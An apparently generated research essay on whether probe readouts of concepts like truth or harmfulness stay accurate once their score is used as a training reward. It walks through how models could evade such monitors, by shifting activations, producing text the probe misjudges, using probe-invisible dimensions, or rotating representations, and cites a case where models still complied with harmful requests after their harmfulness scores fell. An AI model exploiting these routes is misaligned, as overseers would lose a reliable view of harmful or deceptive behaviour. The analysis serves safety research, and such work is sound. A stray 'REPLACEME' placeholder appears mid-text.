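# Does the Stability of Features Under Ordinary Post-Training Predict What Happens When a Concept Readout Is Rewarded?

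## The inference in question and six meanings of "stable"

A language model internally represents text as long lists of numbers. Some patterns in those numbers vary with properties such as whether a statement is true or a request is harmful, and a simple classifier can detect these patterns. Researchers mostly use such classifiers to monitor finished models. A smaller group has tried including the classifier's score in the model's loss or reward, so that training favours whatever the classifier scores as true or harmless.

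The danger is that a model rewarded on a readout of truthfulness will earn high scores without becoming more truthful. Fine-tuning usually leaves a model's internal patterns close to where they were, which is some reassurance, but that finding comes from training that didn't target those patterns. Whether it also holds when training deliberately rewards a readout of the pattern depends a good deal on what "stable" means.

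### Activations, features and readouts

A model processes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, every layer computes a list of numbers, the activations. In Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small open model from Meta, the list has 4,096 entries. A *concept* is a property in the world or in a text that a model may represent, such as being true, harmful or correct. A *feature* is a pattern in the activations that varies with a concept, often a direction in the space of possible activations. The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that models generally represent concepts as directions. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) reviews the work behind it.

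A *readout* is a function that turns activations into a score for a concept. The usual choice is a linear probe, s = w·h + b, which multiplies each activation in h by its weight in w, sums the products, and adds a constant b. Fitting a probe takes an ordinary logistic regression and a few hundred labelled examples, according to *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026).

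Suppose a model had two activations instead of thousands, and fitting a probe for truth gave w = (2, 1) and b = −4. A true statement with activations (3, 1) scores 2×3 + 1×1 − 4 = 3. Another true statement, at (1, 3), scores 1. Two false ones, at (1, 1) and (0, 1), score −1 and −3. With a threshold of zero, the probe classifies all four correctly.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, evaluates a probe without a threshold. It is the probability that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. The toy example has four true–false pairs, and the true statement scores higher in all four, so the AUROC is 1. If the false statement at −1 had scored 2 instead, it would have outscored one of the two true statements, and the AUROC would be 0.75.

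Most changes in the activations need not affect a linear probe's score. In the toy example, adding (1, −2) to any activation leaves its score unchanged, because 2×1 − 1×2 = 0. This may explain why Tsatsos found that the old probe's AUROC hardly changed on successor models, even though the direction separating safe from unsafe prompts had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees.

When a model changes, its developer can keep the old w and b (a *frozen readout*) or fit new ones on labelled examples run through the changed model (a *refitted readout*). The developer also chooses which network supplies the activations. This *reading model* can be the model in training or a fixed copy that only processes the text the model in training writes.

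### Ordinary post-training

Developers first pretrain a language model to predict the next token across a huge body of text, then adjust it in post-training. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example responses. In preference training, it learns from comparisons between responses. *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026) describes the classic method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which annotators rank pairs of outputs, a separate reward model learns to predict the rankings, and the language model then learns to produce outputs with a high predicted reward. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) drops the reward model and trains on the ranked pairs directly, with a loss much like that of supervised fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning can also use rewards that involve no human preferences, such as whether a program passes its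 tests.

The model being trained is called the *policy* because it defines a probability distribution over outputs for any prompt. In reinforcement learning, it generates outputs, receives a score for each, and shifts probability towards those that scored well. Too much of this training produces junk that the reward model overrates, such as repeated text or a sudden change of language, so developers usually add a *KL penalty*. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes this penalty as a multiple of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the policy and a fixed reference model, subtracted from the reward. The reference is the model as it stood after supervised fine-tuning. The divergence measures how much more probable the policy makes its own outputs than the reference does, averaged on a logarithmic scale, so the penalty is zero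 when the two models give every output the same probability.

Most RLHF implementations still had such a penalty in 2026, according to the online textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. But Lambert notes in the *Course on RLHF and post-training* that developers of reasoning models often dropped it.

*Ordinary post-training* means any of these methods, so long as the objective contains no readout of the model's internals.

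### The proposal, and the argument that it is safe

Some properties are very hard to check from a model's outputs alone. Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, give honesty as their motivating example. Probes can detect dishonesty with high accuracy, so a developer might penalise the model by the probe's score.

Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), at the interpretability company Goodfire, make the proposal most clearly in *Features as Rewards*. They address hallucination, where a model states falsehoods as fact. Checking every claim with a judge model that searches the web is expensive. They argue that a model that has learned its data well should already have features for the hidden variables behind the data. A probe on those features can imitate the judge at roughly a ninetieth of the cost, and they used the probe's score as the reward.

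Nanda (2026), in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, points out that developers can put a score into training in more than one way. A developer can apply *targeted pressure* by adding the score to the loss and differentiating through it, so that the optimiser computes how each of the model's weights affects the score. The developer can also apply targeted pressure by adding the score to the reward in reinforcement learning, where the model gets a number for its output but no gradient through the probe.

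Prasad and colleagues ran their reward probes on a frozen copy of the original model. They expected the probes to work on the trained policy's activations too, because the two models shared a starting point, and they cited five earlier studies of post-training in support. The probes did work there, and in its announcement of *Features as Rewards*, Goodfire took this as a sign that the representations are "more stable than you might fear".

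This can be stretched into a general argument: fine-tuning and reinforcement learning barely move a model's features, so the feature for truth will stay where it is. A readout of that feature would therefore keep tracking truth even when its score is the reward, and a model that maximised the score would become more truthful.

Goodfire itself is more careful. It calls the result a first data point in its announcement, and Prasad and colleagues allow that more optimisation might change the outcome. In The Cognitive Revolution's interview *Don't Fight Backprop*, Goodfire's Dan Balsam and Tom McGrath agreed that these methods are immature and probably shouldn't be used on frontier models yet. Wehner and Fritz name Goodhart's law as the standard worry about the general argument, though the argument is still tempting. Once a monitor is used as a training target, it may no longer be trustworthy.

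### What the stability evidence has in common

The evidence for the argument's premise comes from ordinary post-training, which does little to change any given feature, for reasons that may not apply to other kinds of training.

Ordinary post-training puts only indirect pressure on a model's features. Reinforcement learning on maths problems, for example, rewards right answers, so the model's harmfulness feature changes only if the change helps solve the problems or is a side effect of another change that does. If the reward also penalizes a harmfulness score, training favors any change that lowers the score, including changes that don't reduce the harm.

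Ordinary post-training is also usually tied to a reference model. RLHF penalizes KL divergence from that model, and DPO does so implicitly because it is derived from the same objective. The tie is looser in supervised fine-tuning, which normally has no KL penalty, and is missing from the training of some reasoning models. Developers could also add a KL penalty to a probe reward, so this difference between ordinary post-training and training on a probe reward is a matter of habit.

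Reinforcement learning has also traditionally been short. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri and colleagues, 2025) reports that DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, used 100,000 GPU-hours for reinforcement learning, or 3.75% of its pretraining compute. Some runs are still small. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) describes a released model whose reinforcement learning took 40 steps and 763 GPU-hours, compared with about 35,000 GPU-hours for continued pretraining and 17,000 for supervised fine-tuning. Short runs are becoming less common at the frontier, however. Khatri and colleagues write that reinforcement learning compute has "scaled massively", and one of their own experiments used as many GPU-hours as R1-Zero.

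A short training run can make features look more stable than they are. Tsatsos tried some checkpoints trained by reinforcement learning alone and found that their activations had a cosine similarity of at least 0.9998 with the base model's. He left them out of the study because you can't tell whether a probe survives change by testing it on a model that has hardly changed.

### Six things "the feature is stable" can mean

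People who call a feature stable may have measured quite different things. The numbers below stay the same from here on.

1. A feature dictionary from the old model still reconstructs the new model's activations. Such a dictionary, usually a sparse autoencoder, breaks activations into thousands of learned features. The common test swaps a layer's activations for the dictionary's reconstruction and checks how much worse the model predicts text. This is an average over everything the layer does, so one feature can move a long way without much effect on the result.

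2. A refitted readout still decodes the concept. The information is present somewhere in the new activations, in a form that a new probe can find if someone supplies labelled examples.

3. A frozen readout still ranks examples correctly. The old w, applied to the new activations, puts positives above negatives. AUROC measures this.

4. The frozen readout's threshold still sits in the right place. The old cut-off gives about the same rates of false alarms and misses as before.

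5. The readout is still right on the outputs the trained policy chooses to produce. The test examples for the other readout measures usually come from a fixed dataset. Here they come from the policy, after training has changed what it writes.

6. The feature plays the same causal part in behaviour. If changing the feature used to change what the model did, it still does, and in the same way.

The causal meaning needs separate evidence, because a probe can succeed on information the model doesn't use. Elazar and colleagues tested for this by deleting the direction a probe had found and measuring how much the model's performance changed, as *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* describes. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) traced which internal components fed a probe and which fed the model's output. Removing the components that fed only the probe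 collapsed the probe's score but almost never changed the model's behaviour. Removing those that fed only the output changed the generated text every time but barely moved the score.

### How a concept can stay decodable while its readout fails

Meaning 2 is the easiest to satisfy, and the toy probe shows how little it guarantees about a readout. Each cell in the table gives a statement's activations, followed by its score under the frozen probe, s = 2h₁ + h₂ − 4. The shift subtracts 2 from h₁ for every statement. The rearrangement moves true and false statements to new places.

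| Statement | Before | After an equal shift | After a rearrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| True, A | (3, 1): 3 | (1, 1): −1 | (0, 3): −1 |
| True, B | (1, 3): 1 | (−1, 3): −3 | (1, 3): 1 |
| False, C | (1, 1): −1 | (−1, 1): −5 | (3, 0): 2 |
| False, D | (0, 1): −3 | (−2, 1): −7 | (2, 0): 0 |
| AUROC of the frozen probe | 1 | 1 | 0.25 |

After the shift, the probe ranks the statements perfectly, but all four score below zero, so it marks them all as false. Changing b from −4 to 0 fixes this. Meanings 2 and 3 hold, but meaning 4 fails. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, found a similar failure in real models. They set a harmful-request probe to flag 1% of benign prompts, then replaced the underlying model with an updated one. In the worst case, the false alarm rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. AUROC changed by no more than 0.0058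 in any of their 18 main comparisons, so someone checking only AUROC would have passed every one of those updates.

After the rearrangement, the frozen probe does worse than guessing. The concept is still just as easy to decode, because a refitted probe, s = h₂ − h₁, scores both true statements above zero and both false ones below. Meaning 2 therefore holds, while 3 and 4 fail. Real cases are milder. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) tested frozen probes after LoRA fine-tuning, which saves compute by training small add-on matrices. AUROC fell by at least 0.05 in 43% of cases, but retraining the probes on the updated models recovered most of the loss.

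Both of those studies concern ordinary updates, not training against a probe. Nanda guessed that someone who trains a model against a frozen probe could probably fit a new one afterwards, but he listed this as an open question. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) found that he was right for harmfulness. Training against a frozen linear probe lowered the scores of harmful and harmless completions together until the probe classified the harmful ones as harmless. The models still complied with harmful requests. The concept also stayed decodable, since a new linear probe separated the two kinds of text with an AUROC of 0.88 in one model and 0.90 in the other, about the same as before training.

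Meaning 5 can also fail when the activations don't change. Suppose the reading model is a fixed copy. Any given text then produces the same activations throughout training, so the first four meanings hold automatically for that model. But the policy can still produce new text. If it produces a kind of false statement with activations at (4, 0), the toy probe scores it 4, above both true statements, and training will make such statements more common. Re-testing the probe on statements A to D would not reveal the problem.

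Accuracy on held-out examples is a poor guide to this. *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck* (2026) describes training a model to write tasks, with the reward coming from a probe on a frozen reference model. A probe could classify held-out tasks well and still give nearly the same reward to every task the current policy wrote, which left the policy almost nothing to learn from. This failure is less harmful than rewarding falsehoods, but the usual accuracy and calibration figures didn't reveal it.

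## What ordinary post-training does to features

After ordinary post-training, feature dictionaries from the old model usually still fit the new one (meaning 1), and a refitted probe can usually find the concept (meaning 2). Frozen probes (meanings 3 and 4) worked almost as well after some heavy post-training but failed after some much lighter fine-tuning.

### Old dictionaries on new models

The best-known result concerns meaning 1. In 2024, Kissane and colleagues took a sparse autoencoder trained on the base version of Mistral-7B and applied it to the chat version. In the swap test described earlier, the chat model kept 98.85% of its ability to predict text, compared with 99.01% when the autoencoder was trained on the chat model itself, according to Tsatsos's summary of the study. But on Gemma v1 2B, a small Google model, the base model's autoencoder reconstructed the chat model's activations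 poorly.

Tsatsos also reports that Galichin and colleagues ran a similar test in 2026 on newer Gemma, Llama and Qwen models. The base dictionaries did 7% to 8% worse on chat activations. The base dictionaries' features still mattered in the chat models but fired in different patterns, which Galichin and colleagues call feature drift.

*A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (Chopra, 2026) compared this kind of drift with the movement of the activations themselves. Chopra fine-tuned a small Gemma model separately on four tasks, then ran the same held-out examples through the original and fine-tuned versions. The activations barely changed direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.96 or above (1 means identical directions and 0 means perpendicular). Chopra then passed both sets of activations through a dictionary trained on the original model and compared the resulting lists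 of feature strengths. At a late layer, the similarity of these lists was 0.557 after fine-tuning on a task about whether one sentence follows from another, and 0.707 after safety training.

A few coordinates with very large values dominate the cosine between raw activations, as Tsatsos points out, so the cosine can understate change. If an activation goes from (100, 3) to (100, −3), the second coordinate has reversed, but the cosine similarity is still 0.998. The dictionary's lists can instead overstate change. A sparse autoencoder sets a feature to exactly zero when it falls below a threshold, so a tiny change in the activations can switch the feature off. A developer can't tell from either figure how a particular probe will do, because the probe's score depends only on movement along its own w.

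### Comparing two models with a crosscoder

A crosscoder learns one dictionary for both models, so it can show what the new model has added, which a dictionary trained on the old model can't. In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) trained crosscoders on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B.

1. Run the same text through both models and record the activations at the same layer.
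2. Feed both sets of activations to an encoder, which produces a single list of feature strengths, nearly all of them zero.
3. Give every feature two directions, one for each model. To rebuild the base model's activations, multiply each feature's base direction by its strength and add up the results. Do the same with the chat directions for the chat model.
4. Train the encoder and the directions until both reconstructions are accurate with only a few features active at a time.
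5. Compare the lengths of each feature's two directions. Similar lengths suggest that both models have the feature. If the base direction has shrunk to nearly zero, the feature seems to belong to the chat model alone.

The last step was unreliable with the usual training loss, which penalizes the length of each direction. This penalty can shrink a feature's base-model direction to zero even when the base model has a weaker version of the feature. The crosscoder can also represent one shared concept as separate features for the two models. Minder and colleagues found 3,176 apparently chat-only features with this loss, and most were artefacts of these two kinds. They then trained a crosscoder that keeps only the strongest features in each batch and has no length penalty. Most of its chat-only features were not artefacts.

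Those features included ones for requests for harmful instructions, false statements by the user, and questions about the model's own emotions. The features also affected behaviour. Minder and colleagues added the chat directions of the most chat-specific features to the base model's activations and ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model. Over the first few tokens of a response, the more chat-specific half of these features closed 50% of the gap to the chat model's output distribution, compared with 6% for the less specific half. Chat training therefore changes features close to the concepts that a developer might want to reward. Minder and colleagues acknowledge that the crosscoder can't show whether such a feature is new or an old one that now fires on different inputs.

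A frozen probe may not detect even a "shared" feature, because step 5 compares lengths and ignores directions. For example, a feature could have direction (2, 1) in the base model and (−1, 2) in the chat model. The crosscoder would count it as shared because the two vectors are equally long. But with the toy probe from earlier, w = (2, 1), a unit of the feature adds 2×2 + 1×1 = 5 to the score in the base model and 2×(−1) + 1×2 = 0 in the chat model. Crosscoder comparisons of this kind are evidence for a version of meaning 1, but not for or against meaning 3.

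*Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) used crosscoders to compare supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning. Shi and colleagues trained two copies of the same base model on the same 47,000 maths problems. One copy learned to imitate worked solutions from a larger model, and the other was rewarded for correct final answers. In both cases most features had similar lengths before and after training. The fine-tuned copy gained many features of its own and lost many of the base model's, while the reinforcement learning copy gained and lost few. The same pattern appeared in two Qwen models and a Llama model. The KL penalty was switched off, so it can't have preserved the features.

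I would put more weight on the stability of most features than on the contrast between the two methods.

 REPLACEME

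## Indirect and direct pressure on a readout

Ordinary training affects a readout's score only indirectly. Once a developer adds the score to the objective, every update includes a direct push on the score, always in the same direction. A short calculation shows how large the difference can become.

### One training step

Take one text and one frozen readout. The score s depends on the activations, which depend on the model's weights, so s is a function of the weights. Its gradient, ∇s, lists how fast the score rises as each weight rises. The ordinary loss L has a gradient ∇L of the same kind. Gradient descent with step size η changes the weights by −η∇L, and for a small step this changes the score by about

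Δs ≈ −η ∇s·∇L.

The dot product ∇s·∇L is the overlap between the two gradients, and it can have either sign. Suppose a model has only two weights and ∇s = (3, 4). If ∇L = (1, −1), the overlap is −1 and the score rises by η. If ∇L = (1, 1), the overlap is 7 and the score falls by 7η. If ∇L = (4, −3), the overlap is 0 and the score does not change.

Now suppose the developer wants a higher score and adds −λs to the loss, where λ is a positive number that sets the strength of the pressure. The change becomes

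Δs ≈ −η ∇s·∇L + ηλ|∇s|².

The new term contains a sum of squares (3² + 4² = 25 in the example), so it is never negative, and it is zero only if no weight affects the score. With λ = 0.1 it adds 2.5η, so the score now rises by 3.5η in the first case and falls by 4.5η in the second. The ordinary loss can therefore outweigh the new term, for instance when low loss depends on the feature staying where it is. To push a harmfulness score down, the developer adds +λs to the loss, which reverses the sign of the new term.

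*Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) uses the overlap to find which training examples push a model towards a concept. The full method corrects for the curvature of the loss, and without that correction it reduces to ∇s·∇L. The paper also points out that the gradient of a linear score with respect to the activations is w for every text. Training through a linear probe therefore pushes the activations of true and false statements in the same direction at the layer where the probe reads. This fits the first section's result that harmful and harmless completions lost their harmfulness scores together.

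### Ten thousand steps

Suppose each ordinary update moves the score up or down by 0.001 at random, independently of the other updates. Most of the changes cancel, and the typical total grows with the square root of the number of steps. After 10,000 steps, it is about 0.001 × 100 = 0.1. If every update moves the score in the same direction, the total is 0.001 × 10,000 = 10.

The four statements in the toy example scored 3, 1, −1 and −3. A change of 0.1 would leave all four correctly classified, while adding 10 would mark them all as true. Longer training widens the gap between the two changes, which would total 1 and 1,000 after a million steps.

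Giving both kinds of update the same size favors indirect pressure, because a random update would barely change the score. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) calculates that a small set of d directions in a space of n weights contains about d/n of a random update's squared length. For a single direction in a model with 8 billion weights, taking the square root of that share shows that a random update would move the score about 1/90,000 as far as an equally long update along ∇s.

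### When ordinary training pushes consistently

Springer and colleagues set up this random model to argue against it. Fine-tuning a model on harmless data often weakens its safety training, and random updates would almost never do that.

Real updates are far from independent. In *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, Cai, Cao and colleagues (2025) found that one dominant direction in the weight update accounts for more than 99% of the gains in reasoning. In the 2026 conference version, they extrapolated the final update from a short early stretch of training and kept more than 96% of the reasoning performance. If such a steady direction overlaps with ∇s, the score changes in proportion to the number of steps, as it does under targeted pressure.

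An overlap can also develop during training when there was none at the start. Take two weights, x and y, a readout s = y and an ordinary loss L = −x − xy. At x = 0 and y = 0, gradient descent changes only x, so s does not change. Once x is positive, the same loss also pushes y up. Springer and colleagues prove a general version of this for directions that matter to safety. Under certain conditions on the curvature, movement along these directions grows with the square of training time, even if the first updates avoid them. The proof covers only the early part of training, near the starting weights. Their experiments tested the simpler idea that overlap predicts damage. Overlap mostly predicted damage in full fine-tuning but not in LoRA fine-tuning. The curvature term itself took too much compute to calculate.

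Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned small models on datasets that mixed benign examples with material such as bad medical advice, and ranked the examples by their influence on an "evil" direction. Training on only the top 10% to 20%, which applied more consistent pressure, could produce a model that a judge rated as more evil than one trained on everything. Ordinary data had a much weaker effect. One pass through OpenAssistant, a collection of human-written conversations, raised Qwen2-7B's evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3 on a scale of 100, while its instruction-following score rose from 38 to 67. The judge rated the models' behaviour, so these figures don't measure how far a probe's score moved.

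Reinforcement learning can change a trait substantially without rewarding it. In *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) trained a small Qwen model on multiple-choice arithmetic with a suggested answer in each prompt. The reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. When the suggestions were right at least half the time, the model followed almost every wrong suggestion by the end of training in five of nine runs. When they were right a quarter of the time or less, wrong suggestions had almost no effect by the end of training.

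They also tracked 15 dictionary features inside another Qwen model while rewarding it for correct answers to maths problems. Features initially associated with correct answers generally grew stronger in the model's outputs, while those associated with wrong answers generally weakened. Features unrelated to correctness stayed close to where they began. Most of the change happened in about the first five of the 20 steps, although accuracy kept improving after that.

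The figure of 0.1 is therefore closer to a best case for ordinary training than to a forecast. Ordinary training and targeted pressure still differ in what causes the movement. In the arithmetic experiment, suggestions gained influence because following them often gave the right answer, whereas targeted pressure rewards a higher score directly.

### Three ways for a rewarded score to rise

Suppose a developer rewards a model for a high truthfulness score, and the average score goes up. The cause may be any of the following, alone or together:

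- **Better outputs.** The model writes more true statements. This is what the developer wanted.
- **Misjudged outputs.** The model writes more of the false statements that the readout scores as true.
- **Shifted activations.** The model writes what it wrote before, but the same text now produces activations with a higher score.

The toy probe shows how similar indirect and direct pressure can look. At the start, the model writes true statement A and false statement C equally often. It almost never writes E, the false statement at (4, 0) that the probe scores above both true ones. Each cell shows how often the model writes a statement and the score it receives.

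| | A (true) | C (false) | E (false) | Average score | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50%, scores 3 | 50%, scores −1 | about 0%, scores 4 | 1 | 50% |
| Better outputs | 75%, scores 3 | 25%, scores −1 | about 0%, scores 4 | 2 | 75% |
| Misjudged outputs | 50%, scores 3 | 30%, scores −1 | 20%, scores 4 | 2 | 50% |
| Shifted activations | 50%, scores 4 | 50%, scores 0 | about 0%, scores 5 | 2 | 50% |

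The average doubles in all three cases, so a developer watching the reward curve can't tell them apart, even though only one makes the model more truthful.

Soubki and colleagues give an equation that separates out the shifted activations. It turns out to be the Price equation, which George Price developed in 1970 to describe natural selection. Let T be the average score over the model's outputs, and let ω be the probability of a text after an update divided by its probability before. Then

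ΔT = Cov(ω, s) + E[ω Δs].

The covariance term, called selection, is positive when the update makes high-scoring texts more common. The other term, transmission, is the average change in score for the same text. In the table's second row, A has become 1.5 times as common and C half as common. The selection term is (0.5 × 1.5 × 3) − (0.5 × 0.5 × 1) − 1 = 1, which is the whole increase. In the last row every ω is 1, so selection is zero and transmission accounts for the increase.

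A developer can estimate the selection and transmission terms from the old and new models without knowing which statements are true. But better outputs and misjudged outputs both count as selection, and separating them requires checking the statements. The transmission term also needs care because, as Soubki and colleagues note, the model may have started to represent the concept in a different direction. The old readout would then no longer measure the same thing.

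They avoided the problem in their feature experiment by training only the layers above the one they measured. The same text therefore produced the same activations at the measured layer throughout training, so transmission was zero by construction. The selection term alone predicted the change at each step with a correlation of 0.98.

### Which of them a training method allows

The three possibilities aren't always available. It depends on how the score enters training and on which network supplies the activations.

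| How the score enters training | Better outputs | Misjudged outputs | Shifted activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the loss, with gradients through the readout | As a side effect | As a side effect | Yes, directly |
| As a reward, read from a fixed model | Yes, directly | Yes, directly | No |
| As a reward, read from the policy itself | Yes, directly | Yes, directly | As a side effect |

**Gradients through the readout.** The developer runs a text through the policy and changes the weights so that this text scores higher. The text is fixed, so its score can rise only because the activations shift, and a false statement in it stays false. The developer hopes the shift will also change what the model writes afterwards, which it may do if the model uses the direction w to decide what to write (meaning 6). But the loss falls just as much if the model's behaviour stays the same.

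Activations can change a great deal while the model keeps the information it needs. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) defines the *probe-invisible subspace* of a set of linear probes as all the activation changes that leave every probe's score unchanged. One probe on a layer with 4,096 activations leaves 4,095 invisible dimensions, and 100 probes leave at least 3,996. A model could mark false statements in any of those dimensions while still scoring them as true along w. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* also found that the components that feed a probe can be separate from those that produce the text, so training may be able to change the score without changing the behaviour.

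In their hallucination training, Prasad and colleagues computed the reward from a fixed model. A given text keeps its score throughout training, so the policy gains no reward by changing its activations without changing its text. It can still learn to write statements that the readout misjudges.

This resembles ordinary RLHF more than it may seem. Nanda noted, in a reply to a comment on *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, that a reward model with a linear output is basically a probe on a network's last layer. A fixed readout may be better or worse than a reward model at judging truth, but a policy can exploit either one only through the text it writes.

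**A reward from the policy's own activations.** The developer may instead read the score from the policy as it stands at each step. The average score then depends on the weights in two ways, because they determine both what the policy writes and how a given text scores. If π(a) is the policy's probability of writing output a, the gradient of the average is

∇E[s] = E[s ∇log π(a)] + E[∇s].

The first term makes high-scoring outputs more likely. The second shifts the activations of outputs the policy already produces so that they score higher. Standard reinforcement learning treats the reward as a plain number, so it uses only the first term.

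Activations can still shift, since the update changes weights in the layers that the readout depends on. But that shift is a by-product, and the overlap can have either sign, much as with an ordinary loss. Reinforcement learning also cannot favor one set of activations over another for the same text, because within a batch, identical outputs to the same prompt have the same activations and earn the same reward. The overlap could still keep the same sign for a long time, in which case the shifts would accumulate.

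It is uncertain how much protection this gives. Nanda lists as an open question how much harder it is to break a probe without gradients through it. A commenter on his post guessed that reinforcement learning would be worse in one respect, because the evasion it teaches would carry over to more probes, while gradients through a probe would mostly defeat that probe alone. This is plausible because a policy that changes what it writes changes the activations in every layer, so several probes could fail together, whereas a small shift along one w may leave other probes intact.

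### Byrnes's argument about beliefs and desires

Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of brain-like AI, argues that a reward can depend on a model's internal representations without corrupting them, as long as the reward can't update them (*In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training*, 2026). He accepts the usual warning, from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Zvi Mowshowitz, that training against a detector of bad thoughts partly selects for bad thoughts that are harder to detect, but he describes a system that he thinks avoids the most direct form of this problem.

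Byrnes uses the example of human compassion. People react to a friend's suffering when they see it, but also when they only believe the friend is suffering far away. He concludes that the brain's innate reward system must respond to something inside a learned model of the world. Compassion is therefore a case where a readout supplies a reward, and it hasn't destroyed people's ability to know how their friends are doing.

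He explains this with a simplified picture of the brain:

1. Beliefs and desires are separate. A person can expect something without wanting it, and want something without expecting it.
2. Beliefs change through predictive learning, which corrects them when they fail to match what happens.
3. Desires work roughly like a linear readout of beliefs. They take a thought or plan and give it a number for how good it is.
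4. The reward changes desires, but it doesn't directly change beliefs.
5. The system that supplies the reward reads only beliefs. Its output therefore creates no gradient that would make those beliefs misleading to it.

Byrnes writes, "The loop doesn't close," and the earlier formula gives the same result. Suppose the weights are split into belief weights and desire weights, and the score depends only on the belief weights. If the reward updates only the desire weights, every entry of ∇s for an updated weight is zero. The term ηλ|∇s|² is then zero, so there is no direct pressure on the activations.

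This rules out shifted activations as a way for the score to rise without more truth, but it doesn't rule out misjudged outputs. Byrnes added a correction saying so on 13 February 2026, crediting a discussion with Rhys Gould. Suppose a probe for deception feeds the reward, and the system already has two deceptive plans available, one that sets off the probe and one that doesn't. Predictive learning won't create the undetected plan or push the system towards it. But if the system happens to try that plan, it escapes the penalty and becomes more likely to try it again. A plan that only partly avoids detection may earn a partial reward, so the system could also reach an undetected plan by small steps.

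Byrnes still considers this arrangement much less obviously doomed than training a language model against a probe, because the reward can't directly create an undetectable plan that the beliefs don't already contain. How much that helps depends on how many undetectable plans the beliefs do contain. A system that knows a lot about the world and its own training might have many.

Human compassion isn't especially reliable either. When a reader suggested that the brain's readout might be very robust, Byrnes disagreed, replying that people can learn, without noticing, to direct their attention so that they still understand that another person is angry but don't have the unpleasant social reaction that this understanding would normally trigger.

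### Why the argument doesn't cover language models

The argument assumes that the weights that represent the world are separate from the weights that the reward changes. Language models lack this separation, because reinforcement learning normally updates the same layers that hold their knowledge, including those below the readout. Byrnes calls this a "huge disanalogy" with brains. He thinks the straightforward version of the technique is "almost definitely a very bad idea" for language models unless interpretability becomes thorough enough to detect any bad thought, which he considers unlikely. His argument began as a comment on *Goodfire and Training on Interpretability*, a question about the company's plans, where he said he had no opinion on Goodfire.

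A fixed reading model provides a kind of boundary, since the reward never changes the weights that produce the score. But in Byrnes's picture, the beliefs belong to the system that acts on them and keep improving as it learns, whereas a fixed copy processes only the text. If the policy learns something in training and leaves it out of its answer, the copy's activations may not contain it. This may not matter much for hallucinations, because the false claim is in the text, but it could matter a great deal for hidden intentions, where a developer would want the readout to reveal what the policy doesn't write down.

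Another commenter on Byrnes's post suggested building the boundary into the language model with *gradient routing*, which restricts an update to chosen weights. The reward would then change only the weights responsible for desires. The commenter acknowledged that such weights may not exist, that developers may have to create them during pretraining, and that the model might still learn to evade the readout by some longer path. Soubki and colleagues' feature experiment includes a crude form of this idea, since the reward couldn't change any layer at or below the readout. They warn that freezing those layers may be impractical in realistic training. Even with those layers frozen, the policy could still learn to write text that the readout misjudges.

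## Whether a concept the model relies on is harder to distort

The best reason to expect a rewarded readout to stay accurate is that the model relies on the concept. A model that could no longer distinguish true statements from false ones would answer questions badly, so the ordinary training objective should counteract any change that spoils its feature for truth. But training can change a readout's score without spoiling the concept, and this may barely hurt the model's performance.

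### The cheapest way to move a score

If a model's weights are at a minimum of the task loss, a small change to the weights, δ, raises the loss by about ½δᵀHδ. The matrix H is the *curvature*, which measures how steeply the loss rises in each direction. The same change moves the readout's score by g·δ, where g is the score's gradient (∇s in the previous section).

The cheapest way to move the score by Δ is the δ that minimises ½δᵀHδ while keeping g·δ = Δ. At that point every weight gives the same amount of score for a little extra loss, which means that Hδ = μg for some number μ, so δ = μH⁻¹g. Putting this into g·δ = Δ gives μ = Δ/(gᵀH⁻¹g), and the rise in loss is

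cost = Δ² / (2gᵀH⁻¹g).

If the model has two weights and H = diag(100, 0.01), changing the first weight by δ₁ raises the loss by 50δ₁², while changing the second by δ₂ raises it by only 0.005δ₂².

| Gradient of the score | gᵀH⁻¹g | Cheapest change to the weights | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.01 | (Δ, 0) | 50Δ² |
| (1, 0.1) | 1.01 | (0.01Δ, 9.9Δ) | about 0.5Δ² |

Both scores depend equally on the first weight, which the model can't change without losing ability. The second score also depends slightly on a weight that hardly matters to the task, so moving it by the same amount raises the task loss only a hundredth as much. When H is diagonal, gᵀH⁻¹g is the sum of gᵢ²/hᵢ over all the weights, so each extra weight that affects the score can only reduce the increase in task loss needed to move it. The task loss therefore protects a readout only if every way of moving it raises the loss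 substantially, and a model with 8 billion weights has many ways to move it.

Some distortions don't change the model's output. A commenter on *No, detached linear probes won't save us* (2026) pointed out that you can rotate every feature direction in a model's residual stream, the running list of activations that each layer reads from and adds to, by adjusting the weights that write to the stream, and then adjust the weights that read from it to cancel the effect. In the toy example, reversing the sign of every activation and of every weight that reads them leaves the output the same. But the frozen probe now gives the true statements −11 and −9 and the false ones −7 and −5, so its AUROC falls from 1 to 0.

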